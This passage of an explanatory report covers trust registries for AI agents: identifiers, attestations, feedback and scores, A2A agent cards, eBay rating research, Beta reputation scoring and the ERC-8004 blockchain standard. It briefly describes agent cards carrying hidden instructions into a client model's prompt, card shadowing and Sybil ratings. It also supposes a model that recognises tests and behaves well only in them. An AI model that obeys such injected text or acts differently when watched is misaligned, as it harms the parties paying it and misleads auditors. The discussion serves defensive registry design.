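# Trust registries for AI agents: keeping and checking records of past behaviour

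## What a trust registry for AI agents records and how it is queried

A trust registry for AI agents stores information about many agents. Outsiders, called relying parties, can query it before they deal with an agent. An agent is a software system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as calling tools or making payments. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. The registry may hold the operator's identity, statements from other parties vouching for the agent, records of the agent's behaviour, and scores that summarise those records. The registry maintainer decides what enters the registry, how to correct it and who may read it. Many existing designs are drafts or have run for only a few months.

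Suppose a wholesaler lets an agent pay supplier invoices of up to €10,000 without approval. This payment agent receives a bill for €4,800 from an invoicing agent it has not dealt with before, which claims to act for a packaging firm. It can pay, refuse, or pass the bill to a person in accounts. To decide, it needs to know whether the packaging firm really runs the invoicing agent, whether that agent has billed earlier customers for goods they never ordered, and whether it still runs the software that earned any good reputation it has. A name or a wallet address alone would answer almost none of these questions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, lists what an identity would have to link for this purpose: an operator, a service endpoint, a model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

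### Where the idea came from

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed much of the vocabulary with various co-authors. Their first paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), proposed identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) develop this into a fuller design in *IDs for AI Systems*. Their ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any information that might bear on a decision to deal with the system. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which a regulator can use to find that aircraft's incident and maintenance history. They attach the ID to an instance, roughly one user's session with a system, because two sessions on the same model can behave differently if their users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one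 of them. As a starting set of attributes, they tentatively suggest a system card (a document describing the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. If an agent spawned sub-agents to make scam calls, for example, investigators could use the links to trace a sub-agent's ID back to the original agent and its user.

They recommended only limited experiments and named financial transactions as one place to start. A payment service might let in agents that present no ID but slow them down.

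*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes several functions that correspond fairly closely to what registries now try to store. Identity binding links an agent to a legally recognised person or company. Certification covers making, checking and revoking claims about an agent. Incident reporting collects accounts of harm, including those from other agents. The paper leaves whether anyone should keep a registry of agent IDs, or a system of reviews, as a research question.

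Moving from IDs to registries also changes what the record is about. A session that ends after ten minutes can't build up much of a reputation, so a registry needs a longer-lived subject, such as a named service that an operator keeps running for months. However, the system behind that name can change without the name changing.

### Four kinds of record, and how each goes wrong

The operator usually supplies the identity details at registration, and the maintainer may or may not check them. An impostor can register under the packaging firm's name, or a thief can steal the agent's signing key later. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues say a verifiable ID must withstand attackers who alter it in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Existing tools such as encrypted connections and digital signatures partly protect against all three attacks.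 A genuine ID can still contain inaccurate information, because an honest author can make a mistake or let an entry go out of date. Chan and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated its original system card. An operator with a bad history can also escape an accurate record by abandoning the identity and returning under a new one, which is called an identity reset or whitewashing.

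An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that something is true of an agent. An auditor might attest that the agent deletes confidential data after use, or that it cannot act beyond a certain limit without human approval. The signature shows who made the claim, but not whether anyone checked it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites, often without running any checks. One study from 2009 found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. The same adverse selection could arise with agents if the firms with the most to hide also have the most to gain from certification. There are also some claims that even an honest auditor can't verify. For example, current science may not allow useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint, so an attestation that claimed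 such bounds would mislead even if made in good faith.

Clients, monitoring services and possibly other agents write behaviour records. The simplest is the feedback record, which stores one client's rating or measurement of an agent. Ratings are easy to invent, and in a Sybil attack one party poses as many, for example to submit hundreds of positive ratings for its own agent. Tying each rating to a real transaction would make this harder, but *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues in which more than 98% of the feedback records under ERC-8004, a registry standard for public blockchains, had neither a declared payment proof nor a link to a task. Missing records may be worse than false ones. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that if an agent leaks private data, it may be hard to trace the leak to that agent. An untraced leak would not appear in the agent's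 record.

A score provider computes a trust score from the stored evidence described above to summarise how far others can rely on the agent. Any faults in that evidence carry over to the score, which can also have faults of its own, such as weights that nobody outside can inspect or a calculation several months out of date. If the packaging firm switched on an honest invoicing agent last week, that agent will have no score yet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns for this reason that having to establish a reputation often favours incumbents.

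### Directories and agent cards

A plain directory lists which agents or tools exist and where to reach them. One example is the MCP Registry, which lists servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) explains that publishers log in with an account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and must prove they control an internet domain if they want a name based on it. The registry stores only descriptions and leaves the security of the code to the package repositories that host it. A reader can find out who published an entry but not how the software has behaved since.

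An agent card is a file in which an agent's operator describes the agent's abilities. *Visibility into AI Agents* used the term more broadly, for any additional information attached to an agent's identifier. The card format described here is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which one agent delegates work to another. Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), the card gives the agent's name and provider, its skills with tags and example requests, the addresses at which it accepts work, and the way to authenticate. The operator serves the card at a fixed path on its own domain. Because the operator writes the entire card, one for the invoicing agent could list "accurate billing" as a skill without anyone having checked the claim.

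Operators can sign their cards. To check a signed card, a client puts the text into a standard form, fetches the public key that the signature names, and uses the key to test whether the signature matches the text. In the second part of the guide, published on the Agentic AI Foundation's own site, Ghumare writes that signing protects a card's integrity but does not settle identity. The foundation, which now houses A2A, has therefore claimed too much in describing signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". A forged card signed with the forger's own key will pass the check, so the client still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. In an attack known as shadowing, a forger copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which clients send work. A card can also carry hidden instructions in its descriptions, which then enter the prompt of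 the client's own AI model.

Few companies publish agent cards so far. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, reports a probe of the web hosts in a catalogue of API providers. 20,185 hosts answered, and 65 providers served a card. Many of the providers may run no agent, so the count shows how rarely a client will find a card but is weak evidence of what share of agents have one.

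A trust registry has to hold statements from someone other than the operator. AgentFacts, the record format of an index called NANDA, partly does this by attaching credentials to its assertions. A September proposal, *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), goes further by giving each agent a trust card separate from its capability card. When an operator registers an agent, the registry generates the trust materials for each level of authentication that the agent supports. It then enters evidence of the registration in a transparency log, an append-only public log in which outsiders can detect altered or deleted entries, and publishes both cards together with records in the domain name system. The operator receives the certificates and a reference to the log entry. The specified steps establish who registered what and when, but they can't establish that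 the invoices are correct.

### One record, field by field

The invented record below shows what the payment agent might find about the invoicing agent in early October 2026 if a registry held all four kinds of information.

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | harbour-invoicing-01, with its current public key | Maintainer |
| Operator | Harbour Packaging Ltd; matches the company register as of 3 February 2026 | Operator; the maintainer checks it |
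| Software and model version | Invoicing software 4.2 with a language model from June 2026; running since 14 August 2026 | Operator |
| Attestation | "Cannot change bank details without human approval"; issuer: an audit firm; tested on software 4.1; expires 20 March 2027 | Auditor |
| Feedback record | 1 out of 5 from a bakery, 2 September 2026: "billed twice"; evidence link to both invoices and one payment | Client |
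| Score | 81 out of 100; method version 2.3; 1 September 2026 | Score provider |
| Dispute | "The second invoice was for a second delivery"; open since 5 September 2026 | Operator |
| Revocation | Auditor withdrew an attestation on data deletion on 10 July 2026 | Auditor |

Several of these entries need to be read alongside another. The attestation is valid for another five months, but the auditor tested version 4.1 and the agent now runs 4.2. The score dates from the day before the bakery's complaint. A registry that stored only "audited: yes" and "score: 81" would omit the version mismatch and the score's date, which both matter to someone about to pay €4,800.

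The identifier stays the same across the software change. Chan and colleagues would instead give a system a new identifier when its underlying model changes, and would link a fine-tuned system back to the original. A new identifier prevents new software from inheriting an old reputation. But unless every reader follows the links, it also splits the history into short pieces and makes a routine upgrade look like a new agent. Keeping one identifier avoids these problems but requires trusting the operator to report each change.

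The evidence link needn't expose the invoices. The client can store a cryptographic hash of each invoice, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the document, and show the invoices only to someone who has to settle the dispute. On a public blockchain, the payment reference could be a transaction hash. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that such systems are valuable because they make specific claims like this auditable. A matching transaction hash proves that a payment took place, but the bakery may still be wrong about the second delivery.

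The registry keeps both the complaint and the operator's dispute, so operators can answer a complaint that a competitor invented but can't delete bad feedback and leave only praise. Revocations also need to stay visible, with their dates, because a company that relied on the data-deletion attestation in June may later need to show that it was in force then.

### From identifier to payment decision

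In the September architecture, the resolver first drops candidates with an unacceptable status or an expired entry. The requesting agent then verifies certificates, domain bindings and log records. The payment agent can follow the same order for the invoice, with a few steps specific to payments.

1. The payment agent reads the identifier on the bill and requests the record from a registry on its own approved list. It must not take the registry's address from the bill, since a fraudster could run a registry as well.
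2. It checks the status and expiry dates. A suspended agent or an expired registration ends the query here, before any costlier work.
3. It verifies the signatures. The registry's key covers the registration, but the attestation needs the auditor's key and the feedback record needs the client's. It also looks for the registration in the transparency log, if there is one, and for any revocation.
4. It makes the invoicing agent prove that it holds the private key belonging to the identifier. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes this step for a national registry of companies through which AI agents would transact: the agent presents a credential signed with its private key, and the other side checks it against the public key on record. Without this step the payment agent may have verified an excellent record that belongs to somebody else.
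5. It compares the evidence with the agent as it is now. Here the attestation drops out, because nobody has tested version 4.2.
6. It reads the score with its date and method, then the feedback that arrived afterwards, including the open dispute.
7. It applies the wholesaler's own rule. Say that bills above €1,000 require a score of at least 75 and a valid attestation for the current software. The score passes and the attestation fails, so the payment agent holds the bill and sends it to accounts.

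A different company could read the same record and pay. The relying party sets the threshold because it bears the losses. Suppose a clerk's check costs €12 and always catches a bad bill, and that money paid on a bad bill can't be recovered. If *p* is the probability that the bill is bad, paying a €4,800 bill unchecked loses *p* × €4,800 on average, so the check is worthwhile when *p* is above 12/4,800, or 0.25%. For a €60 bill, the break-even point is 20%. A single threshold would be far too lax for the large bill or far too strict for the small one.

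This calculation has a large gap, because a score of 81 is not a probability. To convert it into one, the wholesaler would need to know how often agents with scores around 81 have sent bad bills, and probably only the score provider has that data. Chan and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in 2024, when they wrote that it remained unclear what information would justify rejecting an interaction with an AI system. They also expected some people to ignore IDs, much as internet users ignore warning signs on websites, and hoped that software could make some of these decisions for them. A payment agent can apply its rule every time, but how good the rule is depends on whether someone has compared past scores with what happened next.

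### Keeping old scores comparable

That comparison needs old scores, and an old score is of little use without the method that produced it. Suppose a provider first scores agents by the percentage of their ratings that are positive. In March the invoicing agent has 180 positive ratings out of 200 and scores 90. Over the summer the provider, worried about fake reviews, switches to a method that counts only ratings with a payment reference. By September the agent has 50 such ratings, 40 of them positive, and scores 80.

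The published score falls from 90 to 80, but the invoicing agent may have improved. Suppose that only 40 of the March ratings had a payment reference, and that 30 of those were positive. The second method would then have given a March score of 75, so by that measure the agent improved from 75 to 80. The payment agent, seeing only the published scores, might reasonably conclude that the invoicing agent was getting worse.

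Anyone can check whether a change in an agent's score reflects its behaviour or a new scoring method if the registry keeps three things with each score: the version of the method, the date, and the set of feedback records used. With only the version number, a reader can tell that a 90 under one version and an 80 under another are not comparable, but not whether the agent got better or worse. Privacy law or a confidentiality agreement may force the maintainer to delete some of the feedback records, and then nobody can rerun the calculation. A provider that expects this can publish scores under both versions for a few months before retiring the old one, so that readers can see how the two scales relate.

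When a method uses an AI model to read and grade feedback, the record also has to include the model's version, because the model is part of the method. If the model's developer later withdraws it, the old score can't be reproduced, even from a complete set of old ratings.

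## From past behaviour to a score: lessons from seller ratings

Online marketplaces have turned records of behaviour into scores since the 1990s, and economists have compared those scores with what buyers and sellers did next. They have studied the auction site eBay most closely. Buyers on eBay normally pay before the seller ships, so they carry most of the risk, as does a client who pays an unfamiliar AI agent in advance.

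In eBay's early system, each side of a completed sale could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add a one-line comment. eBay showed a net score next to each seller's name: the number of different users who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one. In 2003, it added the percentage of ratings that were positive.

### What a good record was worth

More than a dozen early studies compared the prices that eBay sellers with different ratings obtained. Most found that better ratings went with higher prices, but sellers with long records also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster, and the studies couldn't fully separate these effects. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that addressed this problem. Co-author John Swanson, who sold vintage postcards on eBay, had a net score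 above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new seller accounts and made up 200 pairs of similar postcard lots. One lot in each pair, chosen at random, was sold under his established name and the other under a new account. He listed the two lots two weeks apart, with the same starting price and information but a different page layout, so that bidders wouldn't notice the experiment. Two pairs were excluded because he had accidentally given them mismatched starting prices.

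The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate passes a one-sided significance test, but it is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to just under 20%. Some of the premium may have come from past customers who knew Swanson's service. When each bidder is counted once per lot, 24% of those bidding on the established account's lots had rated him before, compared with 11% for the new accounts.

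A smaller experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods did not match the description. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs. The accounts with clean records sold 16 lots and the accounts with complaints sold 14, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But the researchers' main guess was that most buyers never clicked past the net score, which a single complaint barely changes. They cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it.

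Buyers who skipped the details missed useful information. Resnick and colleagues also looked at one day of eBay sales from 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller's record was clean, but 2.5% did if the seller already had one such rating. The higher figure is based on only seven bad sales, so the ratio between the two rates is uncertain. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one earlier complaint made no visible difference, since nobody complained about any of the 658 sales in that group.

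An agent's record should therefore show an early complaint prominently, while a complaint after thousands of good jobs matters less. A payment agent can easily read every entry, which the postcard buyers could not. But if its operator programs it to check only the total, it will miss the same information they did.

### Ratings that rise faster than quality

Most sellers on eBay have nearly perfect records. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that the median seller had 100% positive ratings and that even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, cite these figures and ask how ratings get so high. They studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and rate them from one to five stars. In six years, the share of five-star ratings in that market grew from 33% to 85%.

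To check whether the work had simply improved, Filippas and colleagues used a measure of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate. The platform had asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. Over the following months, the private answers became less favourable, while the same employers' public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not rehire the worker, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire, 28.4% still gave four stars or more in public.

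Written comments also suggest that raters lowered their standards. The researchers fitted a model on comments from an early period to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later comments. If employers had simply become happier, the predicted stars should have risen as fast as the actual stars. The predicted stars rose much less, and the researchers attribute more than half of the increase in ratings over six years to lower standards. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

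Filippas and colleagues attribute this to employers' reluctance to give bad ratings. The worker may complain or stop cooperating, or the employer may not want to hurt the worker's chances of finding work. Once most employers give five stars, a four-star rating does more damage than it used to, so employers become more reluctant to give four stars and the average rises again.

The platform made a change that allowed a test of this explanation. After ten months, it began showing the private scores to future employers, but only as averages over batches of ratings, so workers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. Employers had little reason to fear revenge, but a low score could now hurt a worker's chances of getting future jobs. The private scores started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers seem to have raised their scores to avoid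 harming workers rather than to protect themselves.

It is unclear whether clients will be as lenient with AI agents. Filippas and colleagues found rising ratings in four other marketplaces where people deal with each other fairly directly. They suggest that ratings of products on Amazon or restaurants on Yelp are more spread out because those settings are less personal. An invoicing agent is probably more like a product than a freelancer, but a client who knows the two people who run a small packaging firm may still hesitate to give their agent one star.

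Keeping the method, date and data behind every score would not be enough to detect rating inflation, because the calculation stays the same while raters become more generous. A maintainer could ask some clients a second, confidential question, as the labour market did, and track whether the two sets of answers diverge over time.

### Why unhappy buyers stay silent

Fear of revenge played a larger part on eBay. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007, when eBay published each rating as soon as a trader submitted it. About 70% of traders left ratings. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, they would have rated each other in 49% of sales, but they did so in 64%.

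The timing of the ratings suggests that sellers were answering buyers in kind. When both sides were unhappy, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one. The two ratings also matched much more closely when the seller rated second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). A sale that went wrong for both sides could explain why their ratings agree, but it would not easily explain why the agreement depends so much on who rated last.

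A buyer who expects this has good reason not to leave a rating. Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, used the pattern of missing ratings to estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay sales. In one sample from eBay's American site, only 1.4% of the ratings that buyers left were negative, neutral or later withdrawn.

One remedy is to hide each rating until both sides have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. MercadoLivre, eBay's marketplace in Brazil, kept ratings hidden for 21 days, and 18.7% of its buyers' ratings were problematic by the same definition. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that slower post or different habits in Brazil might explain some of that gap. RentACoder, a marketplace for programming jobs, allows a comparison within a single site. After it switched to hidden ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides'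 ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed and programmers received fewer ratings. A study by Fradkin and others, cited by Filippas and colleagues, found that a similar switch on the home-rental site Airbnb reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%.

Hidden ratings make revenge harder but don't necessarily make people candid. eBay eventually stopped sellers from answering a bad rating with one of their own. Klein and co-authors found that ratings then became more informative and buyers more satisfied. Maryam Saeedi reports that the overall quality of the marketplace also improved.

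Designers of registries for AI agents must also decide who may rate whom. If the invoicing agent can rate its customers, its operator could program it to answer every complaint with a bad rating within seconds. Allowing only clients to rate removes that threat but would probably reduce the number of ratings. From a small survey of sellers, Bolton and colleagues estimated that about 41% of purchases received a rating on Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rate, roughly half the rate on the eBay sites.

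Biased ratings can still separate good sellers from bad ones. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fits a model of buyers' learning to eBay data and a survey. In the model, a buyer has a better than 95% chance of identifying the seller's type after 25 transactions, even though the ratings are biased.

For example, suppose good sellers disappoint 2% of their buyers, bad sellers disappoint 20%, and only one unhappy buyer in four complains. The public record then shows complaints for 0.5% of good sellers' sales and 5% of bad sellers' sales. Both figures are only a quarter of the true rate of disappointment, but bad sellers still receive ten times as many complaints per sale.

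Someone deciding whether to pay an invoice also needs to know how large the risk is. In the earlier example, the wholesaler should pay a €4,800 bill unchecked only if the chance that it is bad is below 0.25%. A rate of 0.1% in the registry is below that limit, but if only one victim in four complains, the true rate is 0.4% and the wholesaler should have a clerk check the bill.

### The Beta method

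A score provider needs a way to combine ratings. eBay's net score rewards volume, so a seller with 1,000 positive and 100 negative ratings ranks above one with 500 positive ratings and no complaints. A plain percentage ignores volume, so a seller with a single good rating scores 100%.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method that takes account of both the success rate and the amount of evidence. Treat each task as a success or a failure, and suppose that the agent has some unknown probability of success. Before seeing any evidence, assume that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the plausible values follow a beta distribution, a curve that narrows as evidence accumulates. Its average, the expected success rate, is:

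(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

In effect, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. An agent with no history scores 1/2. An agent with 98 successes in 100 tasks scores 99/102, or 0.971, while one with 10 successes in 10 tasks scores 11/12, or 0.917. Raw percentages would rank the agent with 10 tasks higher, at 100% against 98%.

But this reversal depends on the starting assumption. A uniform prior treats an unknown agent as having an even chance of failing its first task, which is very pessimistic for most marketplaces. Sellers on eBay received negative ratings only about 1% of the time. A provider that knew this might instead add 99 imaginary successes and one imaginary failure to each record. The agent with 10 out of 10 then scores 109/110, or 0.991, and the one with 98 out of 100 scores 197/200, or 0.985, so the newcomer ranks higher again. Because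 the same evidence can produce either ranking, the provider has to publish its prior along with the formula. A generous prior helps honest newcomers, but it also makes abandoning a bad record and starting again more attractive.

The average can't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with 1 success in 2 tasks and an agent with 100 in 200 both score 0.5. With the uniform prior, the first agent's true success rate has a 95% probability of being between about 9% and 91%, and the second agent's between about 43% and 57%. Publishing the counts next to the score solves this problem without extra work.

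Feedback is rarely a plain yes or no, so Jøsang and Ismail let a client split a rating. A client who was half satisfied can add 0.5 to the successes and 0.5 to the failures. To merge feedback from several clients, the provider adds up all the successes and all the failures, counting each piece of feedback only once.

The method can also give less weight to ratings from less reliable raters. Under the published formula, one positive rating from a client with eight good marks and no bad ones for its past advice counts as 0.73 of a success. If the client has eight good and eight bad marks, its rating counts as 0.35. A rating from a client without any marks counts as zero. This weakens a flood of ratings from invented clients, but a complaint from an honest bakery that has just joined the registry also has no effect.

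### What a clean record proves

Operators will often want to advertise a record without any failures, but how much such a record proves depends on its length. If an agent fails each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are similar and independent, the probability that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%. An agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

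Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the result is about 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Beta score with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.917 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.990 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.997 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.999 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.99997 |

A provider that rounds its scores to whole numbers out of 100 would give 100 to both an agent with 300 clean tasks and one with 30,000. But the longer record rules out failure rates above 1 in 10,000, while the shorter one only rules out rates above 1 in 100. This difference hardly matters for an agent that writes product descriptions, but it may be the most important fact in the record of an agent that moves money thousands of times a day.

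The wholesaler would need about 1,200 clean invoices to be 95% confident that the invoicing agent's failure rate is below the 0.25% limit for the €4,800 bill. If it used the expected failure rate instead, about 400 would be enough, because under the uniform prior the expected rate after *n* clean invoices is 1/(*n* + 2). A single bad invoice raises the 95% upper bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so meeting the 95% standard would then take roughly 1,900 invoices.

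All of these numbers hold only if every failure is recorded. If only one in four is, the bound becomes 12/*n*. An agent with 300 tasks and no recorded failures may then fail in up to 4% of its tasks, and it would take 1,200 such tasks to lower the bound to 1%. The silence that Bolton and colleagues documented on eBay would therefore make a clean record far less convincing, even if every rating in it were honest.

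Independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose the invoicing agent sends one customer the same monthly bill 300 times. This is closer to one test repeated 300 times than to 300 independent tests. If the agent adds up ordinary invoices correctly but mishandles partial refunds, those bills will never reveal the flaw, because none of them involves a refund.

### Letting old evidence fade

The Beta method assumes that each participant has a fixed probability of success, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. But sellers can become careless, and an AI agent can change overnight if its operator replaces the model. Jøsang and Ismail therefore included a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the provider multiplies the old evidence whenever new feedback arrives. A factor of 1 keeps every rating at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest.

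With a factor of 0.99, the newest task has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.99, the one before that 0.9801, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 100, however long the agent works. After 30,000 clean tasks, an agent has about as much usable evidence as one with 100 clean tasks and no forgetting. Its Beta score stops rising at 0.990, and the upper bound on its failure rate stays near 3%.

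In exchange, the score reacts quickly when the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent with 30,000 clean tasks starts to fail every time. With the 0.99 factor, its score falls below 0.9 after 10 failures, whereas without forgetting it would take more than 3,300.

The right factor depends on what the relying party fears most. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, the weights must be able to add up to about 30,000, which requires a factor of roughly 0.99997. A provider that chooses such a factor will be slow to notice a sudden decline. It could avoid the compromise by publishing both a long-term score and a recent one. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied did this, showing each worker's lifetime score and, more prominently, a score for the past six months.

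A forgetting factor reduces the weight of failures too. With a factor of 0.99, a failure loses half its weight after about 69 more tasks and has only 5% left after 300. An agent that handles 300 small jobs a day could therefore have a nearly spotless score a day after failing. Reducing the weight by elapsed time instead of by task would prevent this, though an agent could then recover its score while doing very little.

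### When the next job is different

A record is useful only if the next task resembles the earlier ones. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just in time. The honest sales were genuine evidence of how the men would behave in small sales, but a buyer could easily have mistaken them for evidence of how they would behave in a very large one.

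The incentive to cheat also grows with the size of the job. If the 8.1% price premium from the postcard experiment applied to an agent that usually bills €60, its good reputation would be worth about €4.86 per bill. One successful fraud for €4,800 would bring in as much as the premium on nearly 1,000 honest bills. An operator that plans to disappear after the fraud therefore has good reason to behave well until it can send that bill.

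Weighting feedback by the value of the transaction partly helps. Jøsang and Ismail's method allows it, and the labour market weighted each worker's average by the money paid for each project. Suppose an agent has completed 198 jobs worth €50 each and failed at two worth €5,000 each. Its success rate is 99% by number of jobs but just under 50% by value. But this weighting doesn't help the first customer with a large job, because the record contains no large failures yet.

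The payment agent can protect itself better by looking only at comparable tasks. Suppose the invoicing agent has 400 clean invoices, only 20 of them for more than €1,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.75% for all 400 invoices but 14% for the 20 large ones, which is far above the wholesaler's limit. For this calculation, the registry has to store the type and size of each job, or at least a size band where clients want to keep exact amounts private.

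Tests create a similar problem for AI agents. If the underlying model can tell a test from a real job, it may behave well in the test and differently afterwards, which makes the results poor evidence about its ordinary work. Suppose an agent passes all 300 of an auditor's test tasks but recognised 290 of them as tests. Only the other 10 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 26% rather than 1%. The auditor usually won't know how many tests the model recognised. A registry can at least store test results separately from those of real jobs, and auditors can check a random sample of finished real jobs.

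## ERC-8004: agent ratings on public blockchains

eBay decides who may leave a rating, how the site displays it and when to remove it. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for storing ratings of AI agents without a company in that position. It uses public blockchains, which are databases that many independent computers copy and that anyone can write to for a small fee. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, accept or reject each entry under published rules. People write to it from an address, an account that they control with a private key, and one person can create any number of addresses.

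The standard's four main designers work at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The first two of its three registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. Copies on BNB Smart Chain and Base, where fees are much lower, followed a few days later.

### Three registries and one rating

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token with a link to a registration file. In that file the owner lists the agent's name, description, services and the addresses where other software can reach it. The blockchain stores the link but not the file, and the owner can change the link at any time. Owners can prove that they control the web domain in the file, but they don't have to. They can also sell the token, and the buyer gets the agent's ratings with it.

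The reputation registry stores feedback records. The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks on an agent's work, but nobody had deployed it on these main networks when researchers first studied the system.

Suppose the packaging firm from the earlier examples has registered its invoicing agent, and the bakery wants to report that the agent billed it twice. The bakery sends the reputation contract the agent's number, a value, and up to two tags that name what the value measures. The value is a whole number with a count of decimal places, so 9977 with two decimals means 99.77. The contract checks that the bakery's address is neither the agent's owner nor an "operator", an address the owner has approved to manage the agent's entry. It then stores the value and the tags.

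The bakery can add a link to a file with more detail, such as a task number or proof of payment, along with a hash of that file. The contract publishes both in the blockchain's event log, which people and ordinary software can read but other smart contracts can't.

If the bakery later finds that its rating was wrong, it can revoke it. The contract then marks the record as revoked and leaves it out of averages, but the record stays visible. The packaging firm can't revoke the bakery's rating, but it can attach a response, perhaps with proof of a refund. Anyone else can attach a response too, including a service that labels spam.

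To get an average, a reader sends the contract the agent's number, a list of client addresses and, optionally, tags. The contract returns the number of matching records and their mean.

All of this is public, which reduces clients' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal to extend the standard, points out that each rating permanently exposes the client's address, the agent, the value and the tags. A competitor could use these entries to work out which agents a company relies on.

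### From authorised clients to open ratings

The rule on who may rate an agent has changed since the first draft. In August 2025, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent accepting a task to authorise the client to rate it. The blockchain recorded only that authorisation. The client published the rating in a file linked from its own agent card, so it could later change the rating or take it offline.

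A revision of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* with a sample rating dated September 2025 moved the rating onto the blockchain as a score from 0 to 100. The agent still had to sign an authorisation naming the client's address, an expiry time and a limit on the number of ratings.

The deployed version has no such authorisation. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, an April 2026 copy of the official contracts adapted for the Filecoin blockchain, describes the same rule that researchers found on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The change from a 0–100 score to an open-ended number probably dates from January 2026, since the *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* uses the new format and is labelled "Jan 2026 Spec".

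| | August 2025 draft | Revision of about September 2025 | Deployed version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rate | Registered clients that the agent has authorised | Any address with the agent's signed authorisation | Any address except the agent's owner or approved operators |
| Where the rating is | In a file that the client publishes | On the blockchain | On the blockchain |
| Permitted values | No fixed scale | 0 to 100 | Almost any number, positive or negative |
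| Average | Left to outside services | List of clients optional | List of clients required |

Authorisation protected agents from competitors who had never hired them, but it also gave agents some control over complaints, since an agent could let the authorisation expire before a client was likely to notice a mistake. Authorisation did little against false praise, because an owner could authorise invented clients, and Ethereum's text acknowledged that such Sybil attacks were still possible. Under the deployed rule, the packaging firm can't stop the bakery from complaining, but a rival can create a new address and claim that the agent also billed it twice.

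The rules may change again because the contracts in Chain.Love's copy are upgradeable. Whoever controls the upgrades can replace the code that decides which ratings to accept, so the system can have a maintainer even without a company like eBay.

### Many registrations, few working agents

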